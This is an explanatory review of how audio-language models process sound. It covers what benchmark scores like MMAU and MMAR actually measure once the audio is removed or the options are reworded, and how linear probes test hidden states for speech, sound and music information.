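# Measuring and interpreting internal audio representations in audio-language models

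## How an audio-language model turns sound into an answer

An audio-language model is a neural network that takes in recorded sound, usually with a written question or instruction, and generates text. From a street recording, it can transcribe a passer-by's words, identify a vehicle in the background or describe a busker's song. Researchers also call these systems large audio-language models or audio-LLMs. Most combine two networks that developers first trained separately: an audio encoder, which turns sound into vectors (lists of numbers), and a large language model like those used in text chatbots.

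The generated text is weak evidence of how the model processed the sound. If a model answers "a cat" to a recording of a dog barking, the encoder may have lost the information that identifies the bark, the language model may have received that information but not used it, or the model may have distinguished the sounds correctly inside but produced the wrong word at the last step. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by measuring the vectors inside the model.

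### From waveform to language model

A user gives an audio-language model a ten-second clip in which a woman says "the train leaves at nine" while a dog barks behind her. The user also types the question "Which animal is in the recording?"

The clip starts as a waveform, a series of air pressure readings. Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio uses 16,000 readings a second (Chu, Xu and colleagues, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, 2024), so the ten-second clip becomes 160,000 numbers. The software converts these into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. It measures the energy in 128 bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and measures again. The spectrogram has about 1,000 columns, one for each window. Where the dog barks over the voice, the same columns contain energy from both.

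The audio encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. In Qwen2-Audio, a pooling step then halves the sequence, leaving one vector for every 40 milliseconds, or 250 for the clip. A bark of 0.4 seconds covers about ten of them. Newer models produce fewer vectors per second. The Qwen Team at Alibaba chose 80 milliseconds per vector in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and 160 in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), where the same bark gets two or three vectors. In all of these models, the encoder's layers mix information across moments, so no vector represents only its own interval. A vector from the middle of "train" may carry traces of a bark that came just before it.

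The projector, a small trained module, then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. In *Alignment Is All You Need*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) write encoding and projection together as h = P(E(x)), where x is the recording, E the encoder and P the projector. Their projector is a two-layer network that also merges neighbouring vectors. The prompt contains a row of placeholder symbols where the recording belongs, and the projected vectors replace them, as *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes for a small open model. The language model then processes the sound and text as one sequence.

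### Hidden states, positions and the output head

The language model in this arrangement, called the language decoder, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets one position in the sequence take in information from others, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector for each position. The value of that vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3-Omni, whose decoder has 48 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers each. At 12.5 vectors a second, the ten-second clip fills 125 audio positions and produces 6,000 hidden states, not counting those for the question.

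Each position in the decoder can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Fan and colleagues place the recording before the question, so the hidden states at the audio positions cannot depend on what the user asks. The decoder would compute the same information about the dog at those positions even if the question were about the train. The first word of the answer comes from the last position of the prompt, called the answer position. The bark can affect that word only if attention carries information there from the audio positions, either directly or through the question's positions.

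At the answer position the output head takes over. It is a matrix, W_U, with one row for each word piece in the vocabulary, and it multiplies the last hidden state h (after a rescaling step) to give every word piece a score:

logits = W_U h

In Qwen3-Omni the matrix has 152,064 rows. The score for "dog" is the dot product of the "dog" row with h, so it is high when h points in much the same direction as that row. The softmax function then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The model picks a word piece, adds it to the sequence and runs again for the next one.

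This arithmetic means that a difference researchers measure inside the model, even in the last hidden state, may not affect the answer. The vector h may differ reliably between recordings of dogs and recordings of cats, but in a direction that barely changes the scores for "dog" and "cat". If the question is multiple-choice, the difference must instead align with the rows for the letters A, B, C and D to affect the answer, and those letters have nothing to do with animals.

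*PAL* (Alex, Suharitdamrong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the common design, which places audio in the text sequence, with designs named after the vision model Flamingo. These keep audio outside the sequence and insert extra attention blocks between the decoder's layers so that text positions can look it up. Their decoders therefore have no audio positions to read. Audio Flamingo 3, despite its name, uses the common design. *PAL* also tests a variant in which text positions reach the audio through the decoder's ordinary attention, but the audio vectors skip the feed-forward parts. Trained on the same curriculum, this variant matched or beat the common design. Attention alone is apparently enough to carry audio information to the text positions, at least in a model trained that way.

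### What the encoder learned before it joined the model

Encoders differ in what their developers trained them to do, and this gives a reason to expect some information to go missing early.

The most widely used encoder comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts of uneven quality. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits the variety of this data for Whisper's robustness to background noise, accents and speaking styles. This robustness is useful in a recogniser. But the correct transcript of the clip is "the train leaves at nine" whether the woman is cheerful or furious, and whether or not a dog is barking, so training towards transcripts pushes the network to treat all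 these recordings alike. An encoder that treated them exactly alike would lose both the tone and the bark.

The evidence on whether Whisper goes that far is mixed. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which Whisper's vectors revealed less about speaker and emotion than those of a self-supervised encoder. But *Whisper-AuT* (2026) cites a finding by Gong and colleagues that Whisper's intermediate layers do capture non-speech sound. The pressure to discard information therefore removes some of it, but not all. When Jo and colleagues replaced Whisper with encoders trained to preserve the waveform, their models did not get better at recognizing emotion or describing sounds.

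Self-supervised encoders learn without transcripts. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) automatically grouped short stretches of speech into clusters, then hid parts of each recording and trained the network to predict the clusters of the hidden parts. *WavLM* (2021) adds a denoising task to this masked prediction. Its stated aim is to support tasks beyond word recognition, including those that depend on speaker identity and on paralinguistic information (what a voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion or emphasis).

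Neural audio codecs, the third family, compress sound and rebuild it, so their encoders cannot drop the bark without spoiling the reconstruction. EnCodec, from *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022), is the usual example. *EnCodecMAE* (2023) describes how EnCodec reduces each second of sound from 24,000 readings to 75 vectors of 128 numbers. The codec then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, matches the remainder to the nearest entry in a second list, and so on through as many as 32 lists. This training does not reward placing one dog's bark near another's, so two barks with different waveforms may get quite different vectors.

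In practice the families overlap, because developers keep training an encoder after adopting it. For *Audio Flamingo 3*, Goel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) started with Whisper and trained it further to produce written captions covering speech, sounds and music together. A caption for the clip would mention the dog, so this training works against Whisper's original training in transcription. For Qwen3-Omni, the Qwen Team replaced Whisper with a new encoder trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. The training still emphasized transcription, since 80% of the audio was for Chinese and English speech recognition, 10% for speech recognition in other languages and only 10% for general audio understanding.

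### The models that researchers can open

Studying a model's internal representations requires its weights, and most of this work uses a handful of open models. Qwen2-Audio has 8.2 billion parameters and pairs a Whisper-based encoder with the language model Qwen-7B. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) introduced a split between a "Thinker", which takes in audio and images and generates text, and a "Talker", which generates speech from the Thinker's output. Qwen3-Omni keeps that split, and its Thinker is the language decoder whose internal representations Fan and colleagues examined. Audio Flamingo 3, from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, is built on Qwen2.5-7B, and its developers committed to publishing its training data and code as well as its weights.

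Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio differs from the other models in both its input and its decoder. *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes the input at each audio position as the sum of a continuous vector from Whisper and the vector of a discrete symbol from a speech tokeniser derived from a speech recogniser. After a run of shared layers, the decoder splits into one branch that produces text and another that produces audio, so "the last layer" can mean the last layer of either branch.

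These models are one to two years old but still in use. *MISHAP-Bench* (September 2026), which checks for invented audio content, tests Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio alongside Xiaomi's newer MiMo-Audio. In *Audio Flamingo Next*, Ghosh, Goel and colleagues (2026) released three successors to Audio Flamingo 3 that accept recordings of up to 30 minutes. The most recent Qwen model of this type, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), adds a second audio encoder for the direction, distance and motion of sounds. Findings about hidden states in Qwen2-Audio may not carry over to a model with a different encoder, a quarter as many audio vectors per second and a different decoder.

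Outsiders can't inspect the hidden states of closed models such as GPT-4o Audio and Gemini. They can send a recording and read the reply, then send silence instead and see whether the reply changes. This test can show whether the sound affects the answer, but not what information about the sound the hidden states contain.

### Four kinds of audio

These models are trained on more speech than any other kind of audio. Speech carries words and paralinguistic information, such as the speaker's mood, emphasis and approximate age. Environmental sound includes barks, engines, rain and slamming doors. Music has properties such as instrument, genre, tempo and key. Chu and colleagues score Qwen2-Audio separately on speech, environmental sound, music and mixed audio.

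The fourth kind, open-ended audio, consists of mixed or unrestricted recordings that people ask free-form questions about. In one of the training questions that Goel and colleagues built, a man slowly says "thank you" in a disgusted voice while book pages rustle and someone laughs now and then, and the question is what one can infer about his cultural context. No single sound in the recording is enough to answer this. The clip with the dog and the train also becomes open-ended if someone asks where the woman is probably standing.

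The four kinds of audio differ in how easily researchers can study them, as well as in content. To test whether hidden states carry some property, a researcher needs recordings labeled for it. Transcripts, lists of sound classes and lists of instruments supply these labels for the first three kinds. Open-ended audio is closest to what people record, but it is the hardest of the four to study through hidden states because a free-form question about a mixed recording has no fixed set of possible answers.

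### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model, usually on narrower data. According to Zhou and colleagues, developers of audio-language models typically align the encoder with the language model first, then fine-tune on examples of instructions with good responses, and finally adjust the model towards responses that people prefer. Others may fine-tune the released model again for their own purposes, such as recognising emotion in telephone calls.

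Training may update every part of the pipeline or only some. Zhou and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector. In their own comparison, the resulting model matched or outperformed models that had gone through all three training stages, which suggests that the two frozen parts already had much of the ability.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive. Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper way in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

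W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 16.8 million numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses an inner size of 8, so B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W₀, and training changes only these. The correction can shift the matrix's output along at most eight directions. According to *HalluAudio* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal gained the ability to process audio through LoRA matrices added to a frozen language model.

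A higher score after fine-tuning does not show which part of the model improved. The encoder may be better at distinguishing barks from other sounds, the decoder may use more of the information the encoder already provided, or the model may have learned which answers are common in the new data.

### Presence, use and the answer

Three questions distinguish these possibilities. The first is whether the information is present, meaning that the hidden states differ consistently between recordings with a dog and recordings without one. The second is whether the model uses it, meaning that the output would change if someone altered only that part of the hidden states. The third is whether it reaches the answer, meaning that the model ranks "dog" above the other words when asked about the animal.

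A model's hidden states can contain information about a sound that the model doesn't use in its answer. Jo and colleagues make this point about their classifiers, which they trained on hidden states separately from the model. A successful classifier shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it to produce the correct answer. Fan and colleagues likewise write that "Decodability need not mean use", and they ran separate experiments to test for use. A model may also use information without giving the right answer. For example, a decoder could use information about a dog's bark to separate a voice from the noise, transcribe the sentence correctly, and still answer "cat" when asked which animal is in the recording.

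A correct answer does not show that the model used the sound. For example, when a question asks about an animal in a recording, a language model can guess "dog" from the question's text alone, because dogs are a likely answer.

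## What benchmark scores measure and how much of them needs the audio

Most published evidence about audio-language models consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of recordings and questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. A model can answer some questions correctly from their wording alone, so several groups have run the same questions without the recordings to find out how many.

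### The main benchmarks

Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues (2024) built *MMAU*, the most widely used benchmark, from 10,000 clips that average about ten seconds. The clips come from 13 existing collections of speech, environmental sound and music. Its multiple-choice questions cover 27 tasks, such as noticing when a speaker's mood changes or identifying each speaker's role in a conversation. Experts wrote the questions and correct answers, and GPT-4 added more wrong options. Many later papers report results only on test-mini, a subset of 1,000 questions on which human listeners scored 82.2%.

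*MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,000 new clips from internet videos, because models may have been trained on the older collections. The clips average 20 seconds, and some mix speech, sound and music as in real recordings. The questions fall into four layers. The signal layer concerns physical properties of the sound. For example, in one clip someone repeatedly twangs a metal ruler over the edge of a table, and the model must pick the twang with the most ruler sticking out, which has the lowest pitch. The perception layer includes questions such as whether a boat is approaching or moving away. Questions in the semantic layer often depend on understanding what people say, and those in the cultural layer often depend on background knowledge.

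*MMSU* (2025) covers only speech. Its 5,000 items span 47 tasks across linguistics, including phonetics, syntax, prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) and paralinguistic information. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) adds questions about several recordings at once and about where sounds come from in space. According to Zhou and colleagues, its 5,305 items test 49 skills and include recordings up to ten minutes long. These four benchmarks are still the usual choice, and *AudioRSI* (October 2026) evaluates its models on exactly these four.

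An older benchmark, *AIR-Bench* (2024), has one part with 19 single-choice tasks and another in which GPT-4 grades models' free-form answers. It also includes mixed audio, but Ma and colleagues point out that the mixtures were made by combining separate clips.

Scores have risen quickly. When MMAU came out in October 2024, the best audio-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 53.0%. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, September 2025) reported 78.2% on test-mini with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni. That is close to the human score, but the model was tested on a May 2025 revision of MMAU, while the human listeners had answered the original version. The paper also reported 71.7% on MMSU, where the best of 22 models had scored 60.7% at release. On MMAR, the best score at release was 65.6%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues,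 April 2026) reported 70.3% on MMAR for Qwen3-Omni in its reasoning mode. In its ordinary mode, the same model scored 59.5% on the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro. These comparisons leave out newer models such as Qwen3.8-Omni, so today's best scores may well be higher.

Small differences between these scores mean little. A score near 75% on 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 2.7 points either way, and changing the prompt or the grading can shift the score further.

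### Grading the answers

Models often answer multiple-choice questions in sentences, so a program has to work out which option the model chose. Sakshi and colleagues search the reply for set patterns and match the extracted text against the options. This method can fail badly. The version of Qwen2-Audio that was not trained to follow instructions scored 5.2% on test-mini, although a model that heard no audio would score about 26% by naming an option at random each time. The instruction-trained version scored 49.2%.

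Foo and colleagues tested this kind of grading on 185 replies to MMAU and MMAR questions, chosen because the replies' format made the grading uncertain. String matching agreed with human annotators on 26.0% of them, and a language model grader on 97.2%. Because the sample contains only difficult cases, this result doesn't mean that the official graders are wrong three-quarters of the time in general. For their own tests, they extracted answers by pattern matching where they could and passed the rest to Claude Haiku 4.5.

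The choice of grader can change the conclusion. Qwen2-Audio scored 30.4% on MMAR in Ma and colleagues' test, about the same as blind guessing, and 46.3% in Foo and colleagues' test. Much of the gap probably comes from correct replies that string matching missed, though the prompts or model versions may also have differed. Ma and colleagues reported that none of the open models in their main category did significantly better than guessing, but some may have understood the recordings better than that result suggests.

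Free-form answers raise a different problem, since two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. MMAU-Pro grades its 625 open-ended items with a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because this grader has no access to the recording, it may accept a plausible answer that has little to do with the clip. Foo and colleagues found that eight models averaged 66.0% on these items with audio and 67.9% without it. They suggest that audio can interfere with a model's answer when the question already points to one. A lenient grader would produce the same pattern, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

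Free-form questions do not give the model a short list of candidates. If the options for the animal in the train recording are "dog", "horse", "cow" and "sheep", a model needs only enough information to rank "dog" above the other three. Without the options, it has to rank "dog" above every other word it might produce.

A combined score can also mix hearing with unrelated skills. MMAU-Pro includes 87 items that test whether a model follows instructions about the form of its reply, and a rule-based program checks the replies. Zhou and colleagues list 95.1% on these items for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 33.3% for Audio Flamingo 3. The two models' overall averages are much closer, at 59.2% and 51.7%.

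### Removing the recording

One MMAU question asks the model to identify the source of the "moo sound" in the recording, which doesn't require hearing it. Foo and colleagues use the term "text prior" for the part of a benchmark that models can solve without the audio. It includes obvious giveaways like this one and subtler regularities in how people write questions and wrong options.

The earliest controls replaced each recording with noise. Sakshi and colleagues found that MuLLaMa and SALMONN scored about as well on MMAU with noise as with the real clips, while Qwen2-Audio's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores dropped sharply. Ma and colleagues ran the same kind of test on MMAR, and Qwen2.5-Omni still scored slightly above guessing, even though the question writers and reviewers were told to make the questions unanswerable from text alone.

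He and colleagues used 30 seconds of silence instead and tested five open models. On MMAU test-mini the models averaged 49.8%, compared with 25.5% for guessing. They scored highest on questions about environmental sound (54.8%), followed by music (52.0%) and speech (42.7%). On MMSU they averaged 37.8%, compared with 25.0% for guessing.

MMAR was harder to answer without the audio. Models averaged 36.6% with silence, and guessing gives 29.3%, since some questions have only two or three options. That average may be slightly too high, because one of He and colleagues' tables gives Kimi-Audio's score as 46.5% and another gives 40.5%, and only the lower figure fits its scores on the four layers. Using 40.5% lowers the average to 35.4%. The signal layer has the highest score with silence, 45.1%, but its percentages fit a set of only 43 questions, so one question moves a model's score by more than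 two points.

Foo and colleagues left the audio out altogether because silence is still a sound input, and earlier work they cite found that silence alone changed models' outputs. On MMAU, the choice seems to make little difference. Qwen2-Audio scored 38.8% with silence in one study and 38.3% without audio in the other, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.5% and 48.7%. On MMAR, each model's scores differ by seven to nine points between the studies, with one model scoring higher with silence and the other scoring higher without audio. Differences in grading may explain some of this. Both controls also give the model input unlike most of its audio training data, which may cause part of any drop in score. Using a recording from another question would avoid this problem.

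Foo and colleagues tested eight audio-language models with and without the recording, and also tested the text-only language model each was built from. The table gives the average scores in percent. The score for guessing on MMAR is corrected to 29.3%, the figure from Ma and colleagues.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text-only parent model | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU test-mini | 68.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
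| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 29.3 |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple-choice | 50.0 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 25.9 |

They divide accuracy without audio by accuracy with audio and find that models keep 60–72% of their scores without the recordings. The figure is correct, but it overstates the text prior because it includes correct guesses. A model that could tell nothing from the text would still get a quarter of the MMAU questions right by luck, and so would "keep" 36% of a score of 68.6%. Of the points above chance, models keep about 45% on MMAU, 42% on MMAU-Pro and 18% on MMAR. This is still a serious problem for MMAU and MMAU-Pro, but a fairly modest one for MMAR.

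The table also shows that, even without audio, the audio-language models score higher than their text-only parent models. They apparently learn something from audio training about which answers tend to be correct in this kind of test, in addition to whatever they learn about sound. The clearest case is Audio Flamingo 3, which scored 60.9% on MMAU without audio and 75.0% with it, while its parent model scored 45.5%.

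In Foo and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni has the same parent as Audio Flamingo 3 and almost the same MMAU score, 74.8%. Without audio, its score fell to 48.7%. The recordings therefore added 26.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni but only 14.1 for Audio Flamingo 3, a difference that the published scores don't show. A third model, DeSTA-2.5, scored only 65.2% with audio but dropped to 28.1% without it, so the recordings added 37.1 points.

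General language models with no audio training can do well on these tests too. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) gave three of them the questions and answer options without the recordings. The best, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, scored 48.3% on MMAU, while the audio-language model SALMONN had scored 33.7% with the recordings. On MMAR, Gemma scored less than three points above the paper's figure for random choice, and the other two models scored slightly below it.

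### Splitting one score

The MMAU averages from Foo and colleagues can serve as an example of how to divide a score. Out of 1,000 questions, their models answered 686 correctly with the recordings and 446 without. Blind guessing would get 250. Subtraction gives

686 = 250 (guessing) + 196 (text prior) + 240 (audio)

On this count, audio accounts for 35% of the correct answers.

The subtraction treats guessing as a fixed bonus of 250, but a model that knows an answer has no need to guess. Suppose instead that it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random among four options for the rest. Its score s is then

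s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75

For a score of 68.6%, k is 58.1%, and for 44.6% it is 26.1%. Out of 1,000 questions, the models would answer 261 from the text alone and another 320 with the recordings, then guess 105 of the remaining 419 correctly. By this method, the same two runs imply that audio accounts for 47% of the correct answers. The second method is closer to how a test-taker behaves, but it assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all the options, whereas real models can often rule out one or two.

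Both methods also hide the questions on which audio does harm. Foo and colleagues report that 29.1% of the MMAU questions were ones that a model got right with the recording and wrong without it. The other groups follow from the averages:

| | Right without audio | Wrong without audio |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with audio** | 395 | 291 |
| **Wrong with audio** | 51 | 263 |

The audio contribution of 240 is the difference between the 291 questions answered correctly only with the recordings and the 51 answered correctly only without them. Some questions in each group will be there by chance.

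The audio contribution can understate how many questions a model could answer from the sound. Of the 395 questions the model gets right with or without the audio, it may be able to answer many from the sound, including the one about the cow. Audio Flamingo 3's small gain therefore does not prove that it extracts less information from the audio than Qwen2.5-Omni. It may extract just as much but have fewer questions left on which the audio could make a difference.

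### How much of the clip an answer needs

Even when a model uses the recording, it may need only a short part of it. Foo and colleagues cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece separately. Of the questions that needed audio, only 3.0–4.2% were answered incorrectly on every piece. They conclude that nearly all the others depend on short local cues, and that these benchmarks rarely test whether a model can combine information from a whole recording.

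The 3.0–4.2% figure is probably too low. A question counts as solvable from a fragment if the model answers correctly from any one of the fragments, so it gets several tries. A model guessing at random among four options for each of five fragments would be right at least once on 76% of the questions. Luck will have had less effect in the real test, because answers to fragments of the same clip are not independent, but the paper does not correct for lucky guesses.

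Average accuracy on the fragments does not have this flaw, because every wrong answer lowers it. With half of each clip, average accuracy on MMAU fell from 65.9% to 64.6% for music, from 72.8% to 68.3% for environmental sound, and from 67.2% to 57.5% for speech. The larger drop for speech makes sense, because half a sentence often lacks the word needed to answer the question, while half of a guitar piece still sounds like a guitar. The conclusion about local cues therefore seems right for music and most environmental sound, but overstated for speech.

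Some questions barely depend on any of the recording. On the 1,047 MMAU-Pro questions about environmental sound, the models averaged 44.5% with the whole clip and 41.6% without it. The audio added only about three points, so this part of the benchmark leaves little room to compare how well models hear.

### Rewording the options

López and colleagues kept the recordings unchanged and varied the text of the questions and answer options. They tested four models on MMAU test-mini, MMAR and MMSU with all 24 orders of four options. They also had two language models rephrase the questions, the correct answers or the wrong answers, and checked by hand that a sample of 620 rephrasings kept the original meaning.

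Changing only the order of the answer options moved Kimi-Audio's MMAU score between 58.9% and 71.1%, with the highest score coming from the benchmark's own order. Rewording the wrong answers, while keeping the recording, the question and the correct answer the same, had a much larger effect. Audio Flamingo 2 ranged from 27.1% to 63.0% on MMAU, and Audio Flamingo 3 from 46.4% to 73.3%. Qwen2.5-Omni varied less, from 52.0% to 66.0%.

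One cause seems to be option length. The correct answer was the longest option in 45% of the samples, so always picking the longest option would score much better than guessing, with no understanding of the text or the audio. The models chose the longest option in 43–52% of cases, and when it was correct they chose it 71–78% of the time. Rephrased options tend to be longer than the originals, so a model that prefers long options would score lower when only the wrong answers are rephrased and higher when only the correct answer is. López and colleagues observed both effects in most of the models.

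One proposed measure counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every version. With random mixtures of all the changes, Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 69.7% on MMAU but got only 45% of the questions right in all seven versions. This measure will fail some questions that the model can answer but gets wrong in one of the seven versions. It does filter out lucky guesses, because a model that guesses independently in each version has almost no chance of getting all seven right.

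Text-only controls cannot reveal all of these effects. A model may extract just enough information from the recording to slightly favour "dog", but still choose a longer option. The wrong answer would count as a failure of hearing, even though the fault lies in how the model chooses between options.

### Words against tone

Removing a speech recording takes away both the words and the way the speaker says them. If a model then fails to recognise an angry speaker, it may have needed to hear the voice, or it may have needed only the transcript. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark designed to separate these cases. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion, with clips that average 3.5 seconds, and tests models with the transcript alone, the audio alone, or both.

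The benchmark has four conditions. In the first, speakers say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different moods, so only the voice conveys the emotion. In the second, the words and tone express the same emotion. In the third, they conflict, as in sarcasm, and the correct answer is the emotion expressed by the tone. The fourth contains laughter, sighs and other sounds without words.

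Blind guessing is not a good enough baseline here, because some emotions are more common than others and models have favourite answers. Chen and colleagues therefore also calculate the accuracy that a model would get if it kept its usual mix of answers but handed them out at random:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of clips whose correct label is i. If half of a model's answers are "neutral" and a fifth of the clips are neutral, that emotion adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the baseline.

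With neutral sentences and only the audio, five models scored between 16.5% and 34.9%. Always naming the most common emotion would score 16.9%. These scores are poor, but the better models clearly got some information from the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0%, whereas choosing answers at random in its usual proportions would have scored 10.9%. When Chen and colleagues added the transcript, its score fell to 19.8%. The recording was the same, and Qwen2.5-Omni encodes audio separately from text, so the encoder's output still held the information that had helped before. The decoder failed to use that information in its answers when the neutral text was also present. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript.

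When words and tone agreed, the models scored 31–39% from the transcript alone and 31–42% from the audio alone. Ordinary emotion recognition tests use this kind of speech, so a good score could come almost entirely from the words.

The models did worse on the sarcastic clips. From audio alone they scored 36–39%, compared with 39.0% for always naming the most common emotion. But there were only 381 questions in this condition, and most models still scored well above the baseline for their own mix of answers, so the result does not rule out some use of tone. On laughter and sighs they scored 16–23%, below the 32.6% they would get by always naming the most common emotion.

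Chen and colleagues conclude that current models largely "transcribe" rather than "listen". The results for wordless sounds and for conflicts between words and tone support this conclusion. But the results for neutral sentences suggest that tone has a weak effect on the answers, at least for Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the presence of written words removes most of this effect in Qwen2.5-Omni.

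### From scores to hidden states

A low score cannot show that a model lacks information about a sound. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio write descriptions of the MMAR clips and gave them to GPT-4o, which answered the questions without the audio. GPT-4o scored 50.7%, while Qwen2-Audio scored 30.4% when it answered the questions itself. Some of the difference comes from GPT-4o's better reasoning and guessing, and some probably comes from how Qwen2-Audio's replies were graded. But the descriptions must have come from what Qwen2-Audio took from the sound, and it could probably describe things that it failed to use when choosing an option.

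Annotators for Sakshi and colleagues labelled 55% of Qwen2-Audio's errors on MMAU, and 64% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, as perception errors. But the annotators judged from the replies alone, and a wrong reply does not show whether the encoder or the decoder caused the error.

A good score supports a firmer conclusion if the model does clearly better with the right recordings than without them and the gain persists when the wording changes. In a model with the common design, such a gain means that the projected vectors contained usable information about the sound and that enough of it reached the output head to improve the answers.

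Changing one component at a time can narrow down where a model's limits are. Zhou and colleagues kept the decoder and the training data fixed and tried different encoders. With an encoder trained to label sounds, the model scored 80.8% on MMAU's environmental sound questions and 54.1% on its speech questions. With Whisper, it scored 75.7% and 60.4%. The encoder therefore affects which information the decoder can use, but this comparison doesn't examine the representations inside each encoder.

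A model that correctly chooses "dog" may have a hidden state that distinguishes dogs from all other animals. If the other options are rain, an engine and a violin, a hidden state that encodes only a short, abrupt noise could also produce the correct answer. The score is the same in both cases, and it does not depend on whether the decoder identifies the bark in its third layer or its thirtieth.

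## Probing hidden states for speech, environmental sound and music

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a recording from a model's hidden states. If a probe can separate recordings with a bark from recordings without one using only the vectors from one layer, that layer contains information about the bark. The model never writes an answer in this test, so the wording and order of answer options cannot distort the result.

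### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the output of Qwen2-Audio's encoder distinguishes barks from other sounds. She starts with recordings that someone has labelled "dog" or "no dog" and runs each one through the model. The model's weights stay frozen, so nothing she does afterwards can change them. For each recording she saves the vectors at that layer, h₁ to h_T. A ten-second clip gives 250 of them, and she needs one vector per recording, so she averages over time:

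h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_T) / T

She then fits a linear classifier to these averages:

p = softmax(W h̄ + b)

W has one row per class, b has one number per class, and p contains the probability that the probe assigns to each class. Training adjusts only W and b. With two classes, the classifier reduces to one direction in the space of hidden states and a cutoff along it, and a recording counts as "dog" if its average hidden state lies beyond the cutoff. The researcher measures accuracy on recordings not used in training, then fits a new probe for each remaining layer and compares the results.

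Like the probe, the output head multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, but the model learns that matrix during training, while the researcher fits W to predict one property. A probe can therefore use a direction that has little effect on the model's answer.

Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the probe and its labelled data as well as on the model and its training data. An accuracy of 88% therefore reflects more than the layer being probed. In a language decoder, the score also depends on which positions the researcher uses, since a probe at the answer position might succeed by using information from the question's text.

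### What can distort the score

If 80% of the recordings contain no dog, a probe that always predicts "no dog" is right 80% of the time. Researchers can balance the classes or compare the probe's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common class.

Leakage between training and test data is harder to notice. If the researcher cuts one long recording of a park into twenty clips and puts some in each set, a probe for barking can learn to recognise that park's traffic and wind. A probe for anger may learn that one speaker is usually angry. Testing on new recordings or new speakers prevents this leakage. But if barks occur with traffic and wind in every recording, the probe can still score well on new recordings without detecting a dog.

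Averaging causes errors in the other direction. A bark of 0.4 seconds covers about ten of the clip's 250 vectors. If it shifts each of those ten equally along the "dog" direction, the average shifts by only a twenty-fifth as much. Averaging also removes order, unless the vectors themselves encode information about time. Without that information, a low note followed by a high note can give nearly the same average as the same notes in reverse order.

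A probe also needs enough training examples. A linear classifier with 2,048 inputs can usually fit any labelling of 2,000 recordings perfectly, even a random one, so high accuracy on the training recordings is not evidence that the hidden states encode the label. With few examples, many directions separate the training data, and the probe may learn one that works poorly on new recordings even if a better one exists.

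The most basic problem is that a powerful classifier can learn a task by itself. A large enough network can learn to detect dogs from raw waveforms, since they contain everything audible in a recording. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, likewise note that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from any representation that loses no information. Most researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which test whether information is easy to read off the hidden states. This is a narrower and more useful question than whether the information is there at all.

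### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They worked with text, and their probes predicted parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels. A probe can only recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

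selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

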